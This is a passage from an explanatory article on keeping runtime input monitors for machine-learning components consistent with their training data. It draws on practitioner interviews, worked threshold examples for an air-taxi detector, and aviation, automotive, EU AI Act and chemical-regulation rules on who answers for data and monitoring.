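| Unclear design domain | Domain depends on the data available; uncertain context | Data |
| Unsuitable safety standards | Focus on process; no guidance on probabilistic faults in software; safety case that rests on the monitor alone | Both |

Heyn and colleagues connect a lack of guidelines for selecting data to the inability to define runtime checks. One developer was required to collect data "under varying weather conditions" but did not know what that meant. Another interviewee asked how much of the data should come from darkness, rain and snow. Without answers, the data team cannot tell when it has collected enough, and the monitoring team has no figure on which to base a threshold. A monitor could also pick out live inputs worth adding to the training set, but someone first has to define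 which inputs would add variety.

The researchers inferred this connection by comparing what interviewees said on the two subjects. They did not follow a project in which better data guidelines led to better checks. A team can also compute a limit from images that nobody has described, as the air-taxi team did for brightness, but without a description it cannot judge whether the limit suits the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

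The problem is worse when an outside supplier keeps the details of its model secret. "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice," said an interviewee who worked on automatic driving and whose supplier would not give the details. The buyer can monitor such a model's inputs and outputs but cannot build a monitor from its internal features. The interviewee added that when the vehicle behaves wrongly, the developers can't tell whether the fault lay in recognising an object, planning or carrying out the plan. The researchers recommend that companies avoid restrictive intellectual property terms, which a buyer can realistically negotiate only before signing the contract.

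In a later extension of the study, the researchers proposed linking data and monitoring through the system's architecture. Engineers already describe a complex system in several views, such as a diagram of its software components or a list of its hazards. A correspondence rule states what must agree between two views. The researchers want such rules between the views of the data pipeline and the runtime checks, and between the operating domain and the selection of data. For the air taxi, a rule could require the data plan and the monitor to use the same height range. Changing the range in only one of them would then break the rule. The researchers left building and testing a prototype to future work.

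Six experts gave their opinions on the proposals at a meeting of a research project on requirements for car perception systems. All six agreed that the field needs methods for identifying the conditions of runtime checks, four of them strongly. Five agreed with linking these problems to architecture decisions, and one was neutral. The advice on intellectual property had less support, with four in favour, one neutral and one against. The opinions of six people at one meeting can show that the proposals sound sensible to specialists, but not that they work.

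The interviews are also a small sample. Veoneer, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, did most of the recruiting, with help from the academic supervisors, according to the master's thesis behind the study, *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022). The results therefore reflect the car industry more than machine learning in general, and they cannot show how common each problem is. The thesis also reports lack of communication as a finding and lists as a challenge that people understood "runtime" differently.

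### Information that does not reach the monitor

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021), a study from the Software Engineering Institute, examines communication among the data scientists who build a model, the software engineers who fit it into a larger system, and the operations staff who run and monitor it. These groups often have separate processes and vocabulary. The study defines a mismatch as a harmful wrong assumption that one group could have prevented by sharing information with another. From 20 interviews, the researchers identified 140 mismatches, which they traced to 232 pieces of missing information.

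More than a third of the missing information concerned the trained model, such as its specification or test cases. Only 6 per cent concerned the training data. The published percentages work out to 13 such cases, of which eight were about data preparation, three about the data's statistics and two about its version. But without the distribution and statistics of the training data, teams could not detect drift.

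Lewis and colleagues then asked 31 practitioners, about half of whom they had already interviewed, how important it was to share each kind of information. The table shows how many rated each kind important or very important.

| Information | Data scientists (16) | Software engineers (10) | Operations and others (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the training data were prepared | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Training-data statistics | 13 | 9 | 3 |
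| Training-data version | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Metrics and logs from live operation | 13 | 9 | 3 |

Practitioners rated the version of the training data as the least important item, which surprised Lewis and colleagues. For a monitor, it may be the most useful item in the table, because nobody can tell whether a stored limit is out of date without knowing which data it came from. Perhaps practitioners rate it low because they seldom see the damage caused by not having it. A monitor with an outdated limit keeps running, whereas a missing programming interface stops the work at once.

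Live metrics received the most "not important" answers, although they accounted for 20 of the 232 pieces of missing information. One data scientist who was asked to investigate a bad prediction said it could not be reproduced without the input that caused it. The low rating may reflect who answered the survey. In most cases, interviewees could not identify an operations person on their team.

Lewis and colleagues counted only problems that sharing information would have solved, so their results cannot show what share of all failures better communication would prevent. The study also relied on the researchers' own contacts, mostly data scientists, and the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020.

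They propose to fix this with machine-readable descriptions of the data, the model and the operating environment. In one planned tool, a drift detector would read the training data's distribution directly from its description, so nobody would have to copy numbers from one team's document into another team's software. The detector would then compare that distribution with live data using a chi-square test, which measures how far observed counts differ from expected ones.

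### Four ways to divide the work

A company can give the job of keeping the monitor consistent with the training data to the people who manage the data, the people who run the monitor, someone with authority over both, or a program.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The data team issues the limits | The people who filter the data know of every change first | They may not know what a false alarm costs |
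| The monitoring team derives the limits | The people who set the limits know the sensors, the response and the false-alarm budget | They may work from an old or incomplete copy of the data |
| A system or safety engineer owns one shared specification | One person compares the data and the monitor with the operating domain | The document falls behind the data |
| The training pipeline generates the monitor | The monitor matches the latest data | Errors in the data go straight into the monitor |

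Limits set by the data team work well for a simple property such as minimum brightness, but less well when someone has to decide how strict to be. A data team may see little harm in cutting off 1 per cent of images, but on live video that can give the pilots more than a thousand false alarms an hour.

A monitoring team understands that drawback and knows how little memory is available in a car. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that a monitor must be light enough to run on the vehicle's limited computers, which may rule out storing the features of every training image. But the team needs access to the final training set, after all filtering, and needs it again each time the set changes. If a company buys its model from a supplier that won't share the training data, its monitoring team has to build a reference set from its own tests, as a deployer of a commercial language model does.

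A system or safety engineer can ask whether the data and the monitor both match the conditions in which the product will work, a question neither team is likely to raise. If the data cover heights from 20 to 50 metres and the monitor enforces the same range, neither team has reason to complain, even if the aircraft has to rely on the detector at 15 metres. The engineer needs the authority to stop a release, because otherwise the specification will only describe what the teams have already done.

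Existing software already automates parts of the pipeline arrangement. Amazon's monitoring service computes its checks from the training set, and the drone software described earlier exports alarm rules from the stated limits. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody has to make a decision. In the example of the deleted night images, a pipeline would have recomputed the brightness limit and safely excluded night scenes. But the overall rejection rate would have risen from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and operators would have discovered on the first evening that the system no longer worked at night. If the new data had been corrupt instead, the pipeline would have set the monitor to accept similarly corrupt inputs.

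Combining these arrangements probably works best. The engineer chooses the operating domain and the false-alarm budget and approves each release, the pipeline computes the numbers, and the monitoring team tests the result on its own data. For a small product, one person may do all of this and mainly needs to record which data the numbers came from.

### Separate teams and shared mistakes

A serious argument against bringing data and monitor closer together is that if the model and the monitor rest on the same mistake, the monitor will miss the errors that mistake causes.

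Suppose the detector on an air taxi misses a person in 2 per cent of images, and the monitor normally rejects 90 per cent of those images, leaving a hazard of 0.2 per cent. Now suppose half of the misses occur because annotators were told to ignore people lying down. If the monitoring team used the same labels to decide which outputs were correct, it will have counted those images as normal. In the worst case, the monitor accepts all of them (1 per cent of images) and a tenth of the other misses (0.1 per cent). The hazard is then 1.1 per cent, more than five times the original figure. Tests that used the same labels would not reveal this.

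Two separate teams could have avoided the mistake if the monitoring team had labelled its own images. According to Torens and colleagues, the means of compliance that EASA, the European aviation regulator, anticipates would require a developer to establish independence between the measures that reduce risk. Their own monitor is partly independent because it takes height and position from sensors other than the camera.

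One interviewee in Heyn and colleagues' study saw a danger in relying on the monitor alone, because safety had "moved from the model to the monitor". The interviewee thought the model and monitor should provide safety together.

However, keeping the monitoring team uninformed about the data does not make its work independent. A team that has never heard of the deleted night images is just as likely to accept night scenes as one that made the same mistake knowingly. What has to be independent is the evidence. The monitoring team can know exactly which images the data team used and still check them in ways that would expose an error:

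- It can label a random sample afresh, without seeing the original labels.
- It can recompute the limits with its own code and compare the results.
- It can test model and monitor on flights that the data team did not collect.
- It can compare the recorded height with a second sensor.

All of these checks are easier with a shared record of what the data team did. Without the dataset version, for example, a difference between two computed limits could come from a bug or from a different set of images. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, takes a similar approach. It derives the data requirements from the safety requirements, so everyone can see the reasoning, but it withholds the verification data from the development team, who might otherwise tune the model to it.

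Independence costs more because the labelling and flights must be done twice. It makes sense to spend the money where a shared mistake would do the most harm, such as on the labels of people on a landing pad, and to rely on the common pipeline for arithmetic that a second program can easily check.

### What the shared record should contain

The record needs enough detail for someone outside the data team to check whether the monitor still fits the model. The invented example below describes a novelty detector for the air taxi after the night scenes were deleted.

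| Field | Example entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Landing pads 7: 9,700 images, with a digital fingerprint of the files | Data team |
| Filters and alterations | Removed all 300 night scenes; training code crops images at random | Data team |
| Coverage table | Minimum of 30 images per combination. Night: 0. Wet concrete at dusk: 14. Alarm in both | Pipeline |
| Model version | Person detector 4.2, trained on Landing pads 7 | Model team |
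| Score | Distance to the 50th-nearest training image, from features in the last layer before the output | Monitoring team |
| Calibration set | 199 complete normal flights, none of them in Landing pads 7 | Monitoring team |
| Threshold | 0.61, for a budget of 2 per cent of normal flights with a false alarm | Pipeline; budget from the safety engineer |
| Events that force recalibration | New dataset, model, camera, landing site or image-processing code; an alarm rate outside the expected range | Safety engineer |
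| Approver | Name, date and any conditions of use | Safety engineer |

The rank rule for whole flights sets the threshold. With 199 calibration flights and a budget of 2 per cent, the rank is 200 × 0.98 = 196, so the threshold is the 196th smallest of the flights' highest scores.

The expected range of alarms can also be expressed in numbers. If 2 per cent of normal flights raise a false alarm, six or more alarms in 100 flights would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time, and no alarms in 200 flights about 1.8 per cent of the time. Either result is a reason to investigate. The true rate may differ somewhat from 2 per cent because of chance variation in the calibration sample, so a result outside the range does not prove that something has changed.

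Software can enforce much of the record. At start-up, the aircraft's software can compare the installed model with the version in the record and refuse to use the detector if they differ. The training pipeline can mark the record as expired as soon as someone creates version 8 of the dataset. It can also apply the stored limits to the new training set and report how many images fall outside them, which would have exposed the deleted night scenes.

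Other fields need a person, because no program can decide whether an air taxi should fly at night without its person detector, or whether 14 images of wet concrete at dusk are nearly enough. The record therefore names an individual approver instead of a department. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four similar responsibilities that a provider of general-purpose AI has to define and allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider should also give the people who hold them sufficient resources, including access to information. The code deals with much larger risks than a brightness limit, but separating these roles would suit a monitor too, with the risk owner approving the record and someone else checking whether that approval was justified.

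A supplier could deliver most of this record without handing over its images. Counts, filters and version numbers reveal much less than the data. The buyer could see that the training set contained no night scenes and add a rule for night. But the buyer could not recompute a score based on the model's internal features, so the contract would also have to require the supplier either to recalibrate the monitor with each update or to let the buyer run stored inputs through the new model.

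The record can be wrong even if every later calculation agrees with it, for example when the data team forgets to mention a filter. A digital fingerprint shows that the files have changed, but someone still has to look at them to learn what is missing. An approver under pressure can also sign the record without reading it.

### What aviation guidance asks of an applicant

European aviation guidance is clear about which company is responsible. EASA addresses its objectives for machine learning to the applicant, the organisation that seeks approval for a product. The applicant answers for the training data and the monitor alike. Torens and colleagues quote the objectives that connect the two:

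- DA-02: capture requirements for the machine-learning component, including monitoring of its operational design domain and detection of out-of-distribution inputs.
- DA-03: define the parameters of that domain and trace them to the aircraft's operating conditions where applicable.
- EXP-05: give the system the ability to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution.
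- SRM-01 and SRM-02: decide whether the remaining risk calls for a further layer of protection, and provide it if so.

DA-03 and EXP-05 together come close to requiring consistency, since the component's design and its monitor must use the same set of parameters. It is less clear how an applicant should achieve this. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives limited guidance on turning a system's operating assumptions into documents for machine learning, and traceability between them remains a key challenge. The objectives also don't specify which employee has to act when the data change.

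There is even less guidance on thresholds. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for aircraft that switch from a complex function to a simpler one when a monitor detects a problem. Torens and colleagues report that it gives only generic guidance on when to switch, so the user has to work out the thresholds. Generic guidance is reasonable for a standard that covers many kinds of aircraft, but a developer cannot cite it to justify a particular number.

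EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, suggests questions for authorities to ask developers. One is how the developer selected and labelled its datasets and made them representative. Another is how it will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. A developer could answer both well and still have based the monitor on an old version of the data. An inspector could check this by asking which dataset version each alarm limit was derived from.

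The rules are still changing. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that, as of September 2026, the agency had yet to respond to the public comments, and a second proposal was due to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of its concept paper in June 2026, so the wording of the objectives above may change.

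SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft makers, are jointly preparing a standard that is meant to supply more detail, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, explains that requirements for the whole system should guide performance, data quality and the development process. This resembles the arrangement in which a system engineer owns the specification. The standard's first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and it excludes uses in which a failure would be more serious than the middle level on aviation's five-level scale.

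The draft treats one or more models and the data processing they need to run as a single unit for assurance, which should help prevent differences between training and live processing. A separate monitor is not obviously part of that unit, because the model can run without it. The developer would therefore have to link the monitor to the training data in the requirements for the wider system. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments. A page on EUROCAE's WG-114, the working group responsible, gave the end of 2026 as the target.

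### Road vehicles

Five of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed said their companies' safety standards gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One complained that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. Another found no guidance on whether the training data were appropriate and representative.

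ISO/PAS 8800, an AI safety specification for road vehicles, came out in December 2024, after these interviews. It covers both dataset management and safety measures during operation within one life cycle, but it leaves a carmaker to decide how to divide the work among its staff.

ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and its supplier to draw up a development interface agreement, which sets out who carries out each safety activity and what information they exchange. If the supplier trains the model and the carmaker sets the alarms, this agreement is the natural place to require the shared record and set a deadline for the supplier to report changes in the data.

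AMLAS approaches the question through the safety argument. Its stages run from the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and each stage must produce evidence for the next. The deployment stage includes monitoring whether the assumptions about the system and its surroundings still hold. If a team deleted the night images, the argument that the data met their requirements would no longer be valid, and the team would have to revise it before relying on the model at night. AMLAS is not legally binding, and it works only if someone revisits the argument when the data change.

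### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, four articles concern data and monitoring.

| Article | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose |
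| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that describe the system's limits and, where appropriate, the input data it needs or relevant facts about its training data |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system in use, and ensure that any input data under the deployer's control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

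Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses, so the scheme would cover the lender that made applicants' age optional. Suppose a software company, the provider, had trained the model on records that always included age. Under Article 13, its instructions should explain that the model needs this field. The lender, as deployer, would have to keep its input data suitable and watch the system in use. If the lender noticed a problem, it would report it to the provider, who would analyse it under Article 72.

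The scheme is weaker when the change starts with the provider. If the software company retrained the model without records from self-employed applicants, the lender's monitor could go on accepting such applicants. The company would have to keep its data suitable and its instructions correct, and if it read those duties carefully, it would warn the lender. But none of the four articles mentions alarm thresholds or requires anyone to recalculate them when the training data change. The lender would do well to add that requirement to the contract.

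Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Such an agreement would make a supplier's refusal to share information, like the one described in the interviews, harder to sustain, although the Act also protects trade secrets.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

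The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety rules, but requires future versions of those rules to take account of its technical requirements. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 10 and 13. The deployer's duties in Article 26 and the provider's monitoring duty in Article 72 are in other parts, so the equivalent duties for an air taxi have to come from aviation law.

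### How chemical regulation divides the work

Chemical regulation is unusually explicit about what the developer and the user are each responsible for. The OECD's principles require the developer of a toxicity model to state its applicability domain. The user then has to show, for each chemical, that the prediction falls within that domain.

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires this check when a company submits a model's prediction in place of a laboratory test. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the result must be adequate for its regulatory purpose, and the documentation must be sufficient. The company that submits the prediction must show that it meets these conditions, even if someone else built the model.

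The paperwork consists of two standard forms. The developer normally writes the model report, which describes the training chemicals, the calculation and the limits of the domain. In the prediction report, which covers one chemical, the user explains why the model applies to it. For the alcohols in the earlier example, the developer would report the range from ethanol to heptanol, and the user would show that pentanol lies inside it.

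This arrangement solves part of the problem of having separate teams. The user does not have to reconstruct the domain from someone else's data, and the developer does not have to foresee every use. The model report also describes a particular version of the model, so the user can tell which training set a prediction depends on. The arrangement fails if the developer leaves the domain blank, as happened with many of the thyroid models mentioned earlier.

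The user's report can also include expert judgment that a single score does not capture. For example, a toxicologist who recognises a toxic fragment in a chemical's structure can reject a prediction despite low leverage. A company has weeks to prepare such a report, and the authority can reject it before anyone relies on the result. The monitor on a landing aircraft has to make the same check within a fraction of a second, so the developer has to turn as much of that judgment as possible into rules before the flight. The pilot also needs a safe way to continue when the monitor rejects an image.
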